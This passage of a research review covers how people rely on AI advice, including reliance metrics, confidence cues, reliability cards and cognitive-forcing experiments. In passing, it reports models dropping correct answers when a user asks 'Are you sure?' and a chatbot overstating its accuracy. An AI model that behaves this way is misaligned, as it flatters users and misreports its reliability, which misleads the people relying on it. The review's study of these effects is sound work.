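Outcome grading avoids that decision, and luck tends to even out over many cases. But a perfect score may still be impossible. If nobody can predict when the 95% assistant will fail, a weaker user does best by following it every time, which gives her a relative self-reliance of zero. Schemmer and colleagues accept this, and say their measure is meant for tasks where at least some of the AI's errors follow a pattern that people could learn. A low self-reliance score is therefore a sign of carelessness only if the user could have noticed that the AI was likely to be wrong.

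Outcome grading also doesn't account for how good people are at the task. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, Avery and Blake classify images with an AI that is right only 10% of the time but explains itself so well that they always know when it is right. They use its answer when it is right and otherwise answer for themselves. Avery, who is 80% accurate alone, reaches 82%, and Blake, who is 50% accurate alone, reaches 55%. Both rely on the AI almost perfectly, yet their accuracy differs widely. Fok and Weld suggest that researchers either grade strategies or drop the term "appropriate reliance" and measure the performance of the person and the AI together. The second option is simpler, but a poor combined score doesn't show whether people ignored good advice or followed bad advice.

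### Relying too much, or on the wrong cases

Experiments often seem to show that people rely on AI advice both too little and too much. People with AI advice do worse than the AI alone, which suggests too little reliance, yet researchers who grade the outcomes find that most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests too much. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, resolve this by separating how often people follow the AI from which cases they follow it on.

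Guo and colleagues define a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements in which she goes with the AI. The insurance assessor switched correctly in 12 of her 30 disagreements and wrongly in 4, so her reliance level is 16 out of 30, or 53%. They then compare her with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information, uses it as well as possible, and can choose only between the assessor's first answer and the AI's.

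Suppose that 16 of the 30 disputed claims came with receipts and 14 did not. The AI was right on 14 of the claims with receipts and on 6 of the others. The ideal decision-maker would follow the AI when there was a receipt and keep the assessor's own answer when there wasn't. That gives 14 + 8 = 22 correct decisions on the disputed claims and 82% accuracy overall. The assessor also followed the AI 16 times, which was the right number, but she did not always choose the claims with receipts, so her overall accuracy was 4 percentage points lower.

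A colleague starts with the same first answers. He realizes that the AI is better on claims with receipts, but he follows it on only 8 of those 16. He averages 76%, losing 6 points entirely because he relies on the AI too little. Evidence of the AI's good record on such claims might help him. It would help the assessor only if it also showed her which claims the AI is good at.

In symbols, let R be the ideal score, B the person's actual score, and Rₘ the best score anyone could get while following the AI exactly as often as this person does. The total loss then splits into two parts:

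R − B = (R − Rₘ) + (Rₘ − B)

The first part is reliance loss, and the second is discrimination loss. The assessor's R and Rₘ are both 82 and her B is 78, so she has a discrimination loss of 4 points and no reliance loss. Her colleague has a reliance loss of 6 points and no discrimination loss, because his R is 82 and his Rₘ and B are both 76. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the most that combining the person's and the AI's answers could have gained over always following the better of the two. Here that is 82 − 80 = 2 points, so the assessor's loss is twice the possible gain.

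This is a precise form of strategy grading, since the ideal decision-maker is still wrong on 18 claims and the assessor is not blamed for failing to foresee them. It also changes the diagnosis of some well-known experiments. In a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations improved their results when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong, and Bansal's team suspected over-reliance. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that participants followed the AI too often, but that nearly all the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions, so a general warning to be more sceptical would probably have achieved little.

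They also reanalysed a study by Lai and Tan in which people judged hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would hardly have done better than by always following it. Such an experiment cannot show whether an interface helps people combine their own judgement with the AI's.

A third reanalysis suggests that the method of Schemmer and colleagues, which asks people for an answer before showing them the AI's, changes the behaviour it is meant to measure. In an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, some participants predicted whether a defendant would be rearrested before they saw the AI's prediction, and others saw it straight away. Those who answered first came closer to the ideal reliance level but were slightly worse at choosing when to rely on the AI. Schemmer and colleagues suspect that answering first makes people cling to their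 answers, which could explain why their participants switched so rarely.

The ideal score is also hard to calculate because every hotel review is different, so researchers cannot count how often the AI was right on identical ones. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues assumed that the ideal decision-maker knew each observed result in advance, which sets the standard too high. They then repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together, which sets the standard too low, and reached the same conclusions.

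Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, similarly separates how well people tell two things apart from how much evidence they require before acting. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) used it to compare AI systems that recommend an answer with ones that help people test hypotheses. Participants were about equally accurate with both, so accuracy scores alone would not have shown that those who received recommendations settled for less evidence. Expertise did not prevent this tendency.

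### Twenty-two experiments and three ways to score them

Raees and Papangelis chose the 22 experiments in their review from 729 search results, going back to 2018, because these experiments measured appropriate reliance through what people did. Ten used what the review calls the traditional view, which compares the final decision with the advice. Another ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, which it calls the appropriateness view. The other two used the dominance view, developed by Cabitza and colleagues, which asks whether the AI's influence made the decision better or worse. The same behaviour can get quite different labels:

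| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
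| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |

When someone makes a mistake and lets the AI correct it, the first system classifies this as appropriate reliance and the third as "beneficial over-reliance." Rates of over-reliance from different studies may therefore measure different things.

Attempts to improve reliance have had mixed results. Raees and Papangelis count seven studies with positive effects, five with negative effects and six with no clear effect. Second opinions and designs that make people think harder tended to help, while several kinds of explanation made no difference. A poor first impression of the AI made reliance worse.

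These results may not carry over to professional work. In 20 of the 22 studies the participants were novices, often recruited online, and seven studies used simulated AI. Thirteen studies measured over-reliance but only eight measured under-reliance. Most also covered only single encounters, so they reveal little about how a radiologist's reliance on a tool develops over a year.

When most advice is correct, people can raise their appropriate reliance score by accepting more of it, without getting better at judging it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and there was no sign that explanations helped them tell correct advice from incorrect.

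If a study measures only over-reliance, an intervention that makes people more cautious can look successful even when it doesn't improve appropriate reliance. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes a study of three interventions for people using language models. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some versions, but they generally failed to improve appropriate reliance, and some participants became more confident after making poor decisions.

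### Answers that are partly right

All these measures work best when advice is simply right or wrong. In *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a 2024 research synthesis for Microsoft, Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu define appropriate reliance in the usual way, as accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones. They point out that this assumes somebody knows the correct answer and that each output is either entirely right or entirely wrong. Both assumptions may fail for a chatbot's travel itinerary or a long answer about a medicine. A user who keeps nine good sentences and corrects the tenth has relied on the answer well without either accepting or rejecting it. The advice may also change during the conversation, since a model sometimes abandons a correct answer when the user asks "Are you sure?"

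Passi and colleagues think strategy grading suits generative AI better. It helps when the correct answer is unknown, because a user can still have good reason to expect the AI to do better than she would. It helps less with partly correct answers, because someone still has to decide what counts as better when a draft is well written but contains a false date. Researchers could score each factual claim separately, but they would miss misleading omissions.

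The synthesis also applies Schemmer and colleagues' measure more loosely than they do, counting every correct output a user accepts, even if she already had the right answer. With this scoring, the insurance assessor's scores are again 90% and 30%. For practical purposes, Passi and colleagues recommend checking whether the person and the AI together do better than either alone, though they admit this check is less nuanced.

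### From good choices to warranted reliance

The framework of Guo and colleagues comes closest of these measures to warranted reliance, because it compares people's choices with what the available evidence supports. But it records only what people chose, and they may have chosen well for bad reasons. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) make this objection to behavioural measures in general in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*. A user who accepts a correct answer after examining the evidence gets the same score as one who accepts it because the interface encourages her to accept answers whatever their quality.

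Suppose the AI is better than the assessor on every kind of claim, so the ideal decision-maker would always follow it. If the assessor follows it every time because the screen looks professional, she has no reliance loss and no discrimination loss, although her reliance is unwarranted. Researchers could detect this by adding the causal test based on the theory of Jacovi and colleagues, and measuring both losses before and after they change the AI's ability.

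Karnatak and colleagues suggest looking at whether the system makes its limits clear, lets the user inspect and challenge the basis of an answer, and gives weight to her own knowledge. They offer these as principles and have not turned them into a tested scale. A system that met them would give users good grounds for relying on an answer, but researchers would still have to find out whether people used those grounds. For example, a chatbot may link every claim to a supporting source, and a user may still accept the claims without opening any of the links.

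## Honest signals of reliability: confidence statements and reliability cards

Links can make an answer look reliable even when nobody opens them. Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, use the term "trustworthiness cue" for anything in a system that contributes to users' trust in it. Accuracy figures and pleasant colour schemes are both cues. A designer who wants warranted reliance needs cues that differ between good and bad systems and that users interpret correctly.

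### How a cue reaches the user

Liao and Sundar's MATCH model (model, affordances, trustworthiness cues and heuristics) describes how users come to judge an AI model.

Whether a user relies on a model should depend on how well it performs, what its makers built it for, and whether it works in a way that suits the user's purpose. Users cannot observe these facts directly, so they judge the model by cues in its output, the information its makers publish about it, and the features through which they interact with it. These three sources of cues are called affordances. A user may examine a cue carefully or apply a heuristic, a rule of thumb such as "an AI that explains itself must be competent".

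The same cue can help one person and mislead another. Liao and Sundar imagine HealthChecker, an app that suggests a diagnosis to a patient and sends it to the patient's doctor for verification. If the app lists the symptoms behind the diagnosis, the doctor can judge whether they support it. A patient without medical training may notice only that there is an explanation, and trust the diagnosis for that reason.

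Nobody has time to examine everything, so Liao and Sundar want designers to make sure people's rules of thumb usually hold, rather than eliminate them. One such rule is that people tend to think well of an AI that agrees with them. Suppose an AI is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions. The chance that it is right rises to 95% when it agrees with a specialist who is right 90% of the time, if their mistakes are unrelated, but stays at 70% when it agrees with a novice who is guessing. The rule therefore fails the novice, who probably needs it more than the specialist does.

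### Warranted cues and expensive cues

For Liao and Sundar, a cue is warranted if it meets three conditions:

- The system's makers use it truthfully.
- It reflects the model's ability, purpose or way of working.
- It leads the intended users to a well-calibrated judgement of whatever it reflects.

To test the last condition, they suggest changing the model's quality and seeing whether users' judgements change with it, an experiment that follows from Jacovi and colleagues' theory. Because this is expensive, they also offer a shortcut. A cue will probably pass if its users are able and willing to examine it carefully, or if it does not trigger a misleading rule of thumb.

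A true and relevant statement can therefore still be a bad cue. An accuracy figure of 90% may be correct, but it fails the third condition if users take it to mean that the answer in front of them is almost certainly right. Because Liao and Sundar write about trust as an attitude, a cue could also meet all three conditions without changing people's reliance.

Truthfulness is the hardest condition to enforce because users cannot inspect a company's intentions. Liao and Sundar borrow an idea from evolutionary biology, where a signal of strength is believable if a weaker animal could not produce it. They argue that the industry should favour "expensive" cues, which require a real investment of time, money or development work. An accuracy figure requires little investment, while thorough documentation, a record of successful audits and certification by an established review board require more.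 They acknowledge that favouring these cues could push out smaller companies.

An expensive cue is useful only if it costs more for a bad system than for a good one. A polished interface may cost $200,000 whether the model behind it is right 95% of the time or 60%. But to pass an outside examination with a pass mark of 90%, the maker of the better model only has to pay a fee, while the maker of the worse one must also build a much better model. This criterion is closer to the biological idea than Liao and Sundar's definition, which counts any investment as an expense.

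### Tone and length

Tone has a large effect on whether people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people would rely on answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, and on answers beginning "I'm sure it's" 88% of the time. Small differences in wording also mattered, with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's". Every percentage is a multiple of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase. The exact order of the phrases may therefore not be reliable, but the gap between doubtful and certain phrases is far too wide to be due to chance.

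An assistant's tone would be a good cue to its reliability if it sounded less certain when it was more likely to be wrong. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how far this was true of three older models: GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a small version of GPT-4o. The study measured a model's confidence as the probability the model assigned to its chosen answer, which chatbot users do not normally see. The 301 participants read questions and the models' explanations of their answers, then estimated the chance that each answer was correct. Each person in the first experiment judged 40 questions, according to a summary by UC Irvine (2025).

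Steyvers and colleagues measured a calibration gap and a discrimination gap. The calibration gap is the difference between how well the model's confidence and people's confidence in the model match the model's accuracy. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well the model and its readers can separate right answers from wrong ones. People who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated the accuracy of the answers, and the text left out information that the models' internal numbers contained.

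The selection of questions probably explains part of the overestimate. The researchers wanted a roughly even spread of confidence levels, so they included an unusually large share of questions the models answered with low confidence. GPT-3.5 got 55% of its set right and PaLM2 got 50%. Even someone who knew the models' usual accuracy would have overestimated their accuracy on these questions.

In a second experiment, the researchers asked the models to write nine versions of explanations, combining three tones with three lengths. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Tone also affected confidence. When the researchers used an uncertain tone for low internal confidence and a certain tone for high, both gaps narrowed.

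Tone can therefore meet Liao and Sundar's conditions if developers connect it to something that predicts accuracy. Length has no such connection in these results. Tone and length are also easy to fake. Steyvers and colleagues produced all three tones by changing the model's instructions, and the maker of a bad product could do the same.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a similar effect from explanations in general. People answering difficult questions got 37.0% right alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation. The explanation made them more confident but did not make them more accurate.

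### A stated level of confidence

A numerical confidence score is less vague than "pretty sure". Cabitza's *Too Sure for Our Own Good* reports an experiment in which 184 people solved logic puzzles with AI advice, and well-calibrated confidence scores improved the accuracy of their decisions by 20%. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), displaying confidence levels also improved people's performance.

A confidence number is useful only if the system can detect some of its own errors, and older chatbots sometimes could barely do so. *Carnegie Mellon University's AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a test in which Google's Gemini tried to identify 20 hand-drawn sketches. It predicted it would get about 10 right, got fewer than one right on average, and afterwards estimated it had got 14.4 right.

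Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, which tests AI agents from several companies, found that recent leading models were noticeably better calibrated than earlier ones. How well their confidence separates the tasks they will complete from those they will fail (their discrimination) had improved on some tests and worsened on others.

Confidence statements can be perfectly calibrated without helping a user decide which answers to check. Suppose two assistants each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. The first states 70% confidence every time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its statements give the user no reason to check one answer before another. The second states 90% confidence on 60 answers, of which 54 are right, and 40% on the other 40, of which 16 are right. It is also perfectly calibrated, but a user who checks only those 40 answers can find 24 of its 30 mistakes.

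A well-calibrated system does not guarantee well-calibrated users, either. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) compared people who learned from an AI's original probabilities with people who learned from a better-calibrated version. Only those who saw the original probabilities became better calibrated themselves. Those probabilities had a squared calibration error of 0.036, which means they typically missed the true frequency by about 19 percentage points. The result concerns what people learn from a display, so it does not contradict Cabitza's finding that accurate scores help people decide. Designers therefore have to test how a confidence display affects users as well as how well the model is calibrated.

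A company can fake stated confidence as easily as a confident tone, by displaying 95% beside every answer. A user who learns whether the answers were right could eventually notice, but it takes a while, because an assistant that is right only 70% of the time will get at least nine of its first ten answers right about 15% of the time. People who never learn the outcomes may rely on a consistently wrong assistant as much as on an accurate one, as Jones and colleagues found.

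### Links, quotations and contradictions

Unlike the cues above, a link to a source lets the user check the answer. To test whether links help, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, showed 308 people answers from an invented chatbot, Theta. Each participant answered eight yes-or-no questions that most people had got wrong in a pilot study, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Theta was right on half of them, and its answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

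| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column averages participants' accuracy when Theta was right and when it was wrong. When shown only the answer, participants agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong, because intuition tends to mislead on these questions. Explanations made them agree more in both cases. Links made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, which is what a designer wants from a cue. The improvement was still modest, since anyone who always followed Theta would have scored 50%.

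Most people did not open the links; when links came without an explanation, about 28% of participants clicked on at least one. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with AI search that also found people rarely clicked. Links nevertheless made participants more confident in their final answers, partly just by being there. This happened even on questions where Theta was wrong, with confidence rising from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale.

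Kim and colleagues checked the links and found that they were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so someone who opened one had a fair chance of discovering that Theta was wrong. They also cite research showing that AI search engines often gave inaccurate sources or made statements that their sources did not support. The three-quarters of users who never click would not notice if a product's links were bad.

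Quotations can make this worse by giving users a reason not to look further. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged factual claims using ChatGPT's explanations or passages from a search. Some said an explanation looked convincing because it quoted the passages, even when the quotation or reasoning was wrong. When ChatGPT's explanation was wrong, people who read the passages themselves were right 54% of the time, compared with 49% for people with no help.

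Kim and colleagues also found a cue that nobody had designed, which was contradictions within Theta's explanations. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained a contradiction than when it was consistent or absent. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained one. For example, one explanation included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave were 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half.

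None of the 12 explanations for correct answers contained a contradiction, so finding one is strong evidence of a mistake. The absence of a contradiction is only weak evidence that an answer is right, because just 12 of the 21 explanations without one (57%) supported a correct answer. Kim and colleagues suggest that interfaces could highlight contradictions. This would help with errors that show up in the text, but it would also give developers a reason to make answers more consistent, which would remove the cue without necessarily removing the errors.

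### A score from someone else

Companies have a motive to exaggerate their own products' reliability, so a score from an independent tester is more likely to be truthful. It is also the hardest to fake of the cues considered here, though a company could still tune its system to a test whose questions it knows in advance. To address such weaknesses in fixed tests, Princeton University recommends that testers vary the tasks, for example by renaming fields or introducing faults, and repeat the tests regularly in case a system has got worse.

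The score's relevance depends on which tasks were tested. Princeton's results vary so much by task type that an agent that does well on open-ended reasoning may struggle with structured customer service.

People may also fail to use a relevant score. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* were told that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. If that record held for the questions in the experiment, they would have got about 76% right by always following the AI, but they got about 50%. They relied on the AI too little even though they knew its past accuracy.

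### Reliability cards: an experiment with 917 people

A reliability card shows users how reliable an assistant is on the kind of task they have just given it. It is more specific than an overall score, and much more specific than a blanket warning that AI makes mistakes. *TechRepublic's AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026) reports research in which such warnings had weak and mixed effects.

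The most direct test of the idea grew out of research on how people judge themselves. An earlier study by the same research group, described in *Neuroscience News' When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*, found that people did better with ChatGPT's help but overestimated how well they had done. In *Beyond "ChatGPT Can Make Mistakes"*, Welsch (2026) set out to compare ways of correcting this overestimation. Eleven experts suggested 30 methods, which Welsch classified by when they act, whether users judge their own competence or the system's, and who supplies the cue.

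In the experiment, 917 people worked on 12 planning and organizing problems with an AI assistant. One group used a plain assistant. The others used one with a reliability card for each task, contrasting replies, pauses during the work, or time to reflect after each problem.

Reliability cards and contrasting replies both reduced overconfidence and estimation error, the difference between how well people thought they had done and how well they had done. When Welsch analyzed all the problems together, people's confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better. But Welsch did not establish that task performance improved, or that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better, on average, within the same problem.

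These results are consistent with each other if the cards taught people which problems were hard. In the invented figures below, 100 people each attempt two problems.

| | Easy problem | Hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| People who get it right | 90 | 30 |
| Average confidence without a card | 70% | 70% |
| Average confidence with a card | 85% | 40% |

Without cards, people are 70% confident on average and right 60% of the time. With cards, their average confidence falls to 62.5%, so they are much less overconfident. Across both problems, they are now on average 74% confident in right answers and 46% confident in wrong ones. But everyone who attempts the hard problem sees the same card, so the 30 who get it right are no more confident than the 70 who get it wrong. Nobody has found a mistake, and the number of right answers is still 120 out of 200.

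This is only one possible explanation, and it fits the cards better than the contrasting replies. Two different answers to the same problem could in principle help someone notice an error. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested something similar by showing people an AI model's two best answers to each of 122 questions on which the model had low confidence. This raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had got right. When the model's first answer was wrong, seeing the second helped little, raising accuracy by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance.

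Another experiment, *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), found that a tutorial helped people judge their own performance on logical reasoning problems but had no clear effect on how often they reached the right answer when the AI misled them. The estimated effect was −0.014 (95% confidence interval −0.089 to 0.060).

These two results make it unsafe to assume that better self-assessment improves performance, though neither proves that it never does. A card can make a user doubt a plan, but she then needs some way to get a better one, such as more time, a colleague's help or enough knowledge to correct it herself. If she has none of these and must hand something in, she will hand in the same plan and feel less sure of it.

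Doubt about an AI's advice is more valuable when the user is free to do nothing. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) describes five experiments with 3,132 people, in which participants could decline to answer difficult questions and the AI's advice was deliberately wrong. People with access to the AI almost never declined. They answered correctly about a third as often as people without it, and were nearly twice as confident. When the researchers rewarded right answers and penalized wrong ones, people followed the advice less and declined more often, though still far less often than people without the AI. A reliability card that persuaded some of them to decline would have prevented mistakes without producing any more right answers, so an experiment that counts only right answers would miss this benefit.

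So Welsch's result supports using reliability cards to help people judge their own performance more accurately, but a company that advertised the cards as making people better at their work would be going beyond the evidence.

### "Right 9 times in 10 on tasks like this"

The most important words on a reliability card are "tasks like this". Suppose an assistant plans train journeys, and its developer tests it on 1,000 of them.

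| Journey | Tested | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within one country | 900 | 846 | 94% |
| Across a border | 100 | 54 | 54% |
| All journeys | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

A card reads "right 9 times in 10 on train journeys", which is true. A user planning a cross-border trip sees it and expects a 90% chance of a good plan, but her real chance is 54%.

The difference is large enough to change what she should do. She should accept the plan only if its chance of being good is above 70%, given the gains and losses in the earlier example based on Zahedi and colleagues' formula. Accepting it would gain her 5 points on average at 90% but lose her 13 at 54%. Planning the trip herself would lose her only 5.

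The card's figure is true and describes the assistant's ability, so the card meets Liao and Sundar's conditions of truthfulness and relevance. It fails their calibration condition, at least for this user. It would also fail the causal test for her kind of task. If an update reduced accuracy on border crossings from 54% to 44%, the overall figure would drop only from 90% to 89%, and her reliance would hardly change.

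The average can mislead even someone with no particular journey in mind, because people have little reason to ask about a direct train they take every week. If they mostly ask the assistant about trips they find confusing, half of their questions might involve a border, compared with only a tenth of the test journeys. The assistant would then answer 74% of their questions correctly, while its card would still show 90%.

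Real models have hard subsets like this one. On the 122 low-confidence questions in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, the model was right on 46, or 38%. A user who relied on its average score across all questions would have been badly misled about these. The model's low confidence identified these hard questions, so a developer could have used the confidence score to choose which card to show.

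Giving each kind of journey its own card would help, but each card would then be based on fewer test cases, making its accuracy rate less certain. If the assistant is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 88% to 92%. If it is right in 9 of 10, the interval runs from about 55% to almost 100%. Both cards could read "right 9 times in 10", but the second result is compatible with an assistant that fails almost half the time. A card should therefore give the number of cases as well as the rate.

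The assistant also has to put each request in the right category. The train from Salzburg to Innsbruck starts and ends in Austria but usually runs through Germany. Software that looked only at the endpoints would show the 94% card, and nothing on the screen would alert the traveller to the mistake. A developer who chooses the categories may also be tempted to hide failures by including them in larger, more successful groups.

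Even for a well-chosen category, "9 times in 10" is ambiguous when someone uses the assistant repeatedly. The assistant might plan nine journeys correctly every time and always fail on the tenth, or it might have a 90% chance of success on each attempt at any journey. In the second case, a user can often catch a mistake by asking again and comparing the plans, but in the first she will keep getting the same wrong plan. Researchers at Princeton University found that agents which can complete a task often fail to do so consistently, so the second kind of failure is common. The risk of such a failure also grows with the number of journeys. An assistant with an independent 90% chance on each of five journeys gets all five right only 59% of the time.

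An honest card for the border-crossing traveller might read: "Right on 54 of 100 journeys across a border, tested in October. Check the connections with the train company." This is less reassuring than "9 times in 10", but it shows her which part of the plan to check. For a journey unlike any the developer has tested, the card should give no percentage.

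## Making users stop and think: cognitive forcing

A card that tells a traveller to check her connections helps only if she checks them. Some designers therefore add friction, such as a delay, a question or an extra step, to make people think before they accept an output. Hospitals guard against hasty diagnoses in a similar way, with checklists or a rule that a doctor must first exclude an alternative. Medical researchers call these measures cognitive forcing functions. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied them to AI advice, and much of the later research on friction builds on its experiment.

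Researchers have proposed that explanations rarely stop people from following bad AI advice because people mostly decide by rules of thumb, since careful analysis is tiring. Someone who gets 20 suggestions with 20 explanations doesn't study each one, but forms a general impression of how competent the AI is and follows or ignores it accordingly. If they are right, better explanations won't help much unless something makes people read them.

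### The meal experiment

Participants looked at photographs of meals and, for each one, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. They made each choice from a list of about ten options, so someone guessing would get both right about 1% of the time.

A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognized in a photograph of each meal and suggested replacements, with figures for flavour and carbohydrates. In a quarter of the meals, it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else. Anyone who compared the list with the photograph could notice the omission.

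Some participants had no AI. Others saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, in one version with a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. The rest used one of three forcing designs:

- **Decide first:** they chose without help, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer.
- **Wait:** they saw the suggestion only after 30 seconds.
- **Ask:** they saw it only if they clicked a button.

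The analysis covered 199 people. These are the results for the first choice, which ingredient to remove:

| | No AI | Ordinary explanations | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did much better on those meals. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show whether a 30-second wait works better than a button.

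Forcing did not improve performance overall. Since it helped on the meals the AI got wrong, it probably did some harm on the others. A rough calculation from the rounded averages suggests that when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time with ordinary explanations and 67% with forcing. The difference could be due to chance, but it suggests that forcing made people follow the AI less whether or not it was right.

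### Who benefited, and who minded

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than ordinary explanations (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but they did not find the task harder. They also trusted the AI slightly less and were slightly less keen to use the system often, though these differences were not significant.

Buçinca and colleagues nevertheless conclude that effective designs tend to be unpopular. Their evidence is that people who liked and trusted the system they used least did best when the AI was wrong. A simpler explanation is that people who distrust an AI reject more of its advice, including its bad advice, whatever the interface looks like. The correlation therefore doesn't show that friction has to be unpleasant to work.

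To see who benefited, the researchers also divided participants by need for cognition, a measure of how much a person enjoys mental effort. When the AI was wrong, forcing helped both groups choose the right ingredient to remove, raising the share who did so from 8% to 29% among people high in need for cognition and from 9% to 26% among the rest. The groups differed more in how often they got both choices right. That share rose significantly in the first group, from 2% to 11%, but the rise from 3% to 6% in the second was not significant.

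Buçinca and colleagues infer from this that forcing mostly helps people who already do well, but a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other do not establish that the groups differ. People who enjoyed mental effort also liked the forcing designs less than ordinary explanations, while the others rated the two about the same.

### Questions about an AI's plan

Researchers later studied what users should think about when an interface makes them stop. AI systems now often show a plan before they carry out a long task, and users can approve a bad plan as carelessly as a bad answer. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and draft. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step.

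Before giving feedback on the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's assumptions. Another considered what would happen if an important step changed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

People who examined assumptions accepted flawed plans less often than people who answered "what if" questions. But they did not do significantly better than people who answered no questions, and they judged the plans less accurately than that group in a statistical model that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks. Answering both sets of questions did not help either, though participants rated this combination the most helpful. These results give little evidence that questions about a plan reduce over-reliance, and some evidence that users cannot tell which questions help them.

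### Interrupting only when trust is very high or low

Another approach is to choose more carefully when to make users stop and think. Tejas Srinivasan and Jesse Thomason tested this in *Adjust for Trust*. Members of the public answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. Each person worked through 30 problems. For each problem, they answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, and answered again. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

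These ratings predicted whether people followed the AI's advice. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower, but when their trust was low, they also rejected more of its correct diagnoses.

The researchers then made the interface respond to the ratings. If someone's trust was below 5, the AI gave reasons for its answer. If it was above 8, the AI gave a counter-explanation, one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong. In a separate experiment, people with high trust had to wait ten seconds before making their final decision.

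Srinivasan and Thomason report up to 38% less inappropriate reliance and up to 20% better accuracy, but these figures come from different experiments. Supporting explanations given to people with low trust reduced inappropriate reliance by 9% to 38%, with the largest reductions when the AI overstated its confidence. Counter-explanations given to people with high trust improved accuracy by 8% to 20%.

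Both figures cover only problems where the person and the AI initially disagreed. "Inappropriate reliance" here is the share of wrong advice that people accepted plus the share of correct advice that they rejected. It can therefore reach 200%, and a 38% reduction does not mean 38% fewer mistakes.

The ten-second pause also reduced over-reliance. Explanations shown on every problem worked less well than those shown only when trust was very high or low, and sometimes worse than no explanations at all. When the researchers replaced the simulated AI with a small language model, adapting its explanations to users' trust raised accuracy from 58.4% to 67.8% on problems where trust was high or low.

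The method depends on people reporting their trust after every problem, which few would do with a real product. The researchers also tried to infer trust from session records, but none of their methods worked well. The best scored 0.5, where 1 means finding every moment of high or low trust with no false alarms. Participants also learned the correct answer to each problem, which chatbot users often don't.

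A deeper problem with using trust as the trigger is that it doesn't account for whether the trust is warranted. Suppose an assistant is right 99% of the time, and a user who has seen its results rates her trust in it 9 out of 10. Her trust is warranted, but the interface would still give her reasons to doubt every answer. Srinivasan and Thomason recognize this and suggest that future systems compare trust with the assistant's actual reliability.

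A record of what users accept would be no better as a trigger. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) points out that such a record does not show whether reliance is well-founded or blind.

### Six ways to slow down a chatbot

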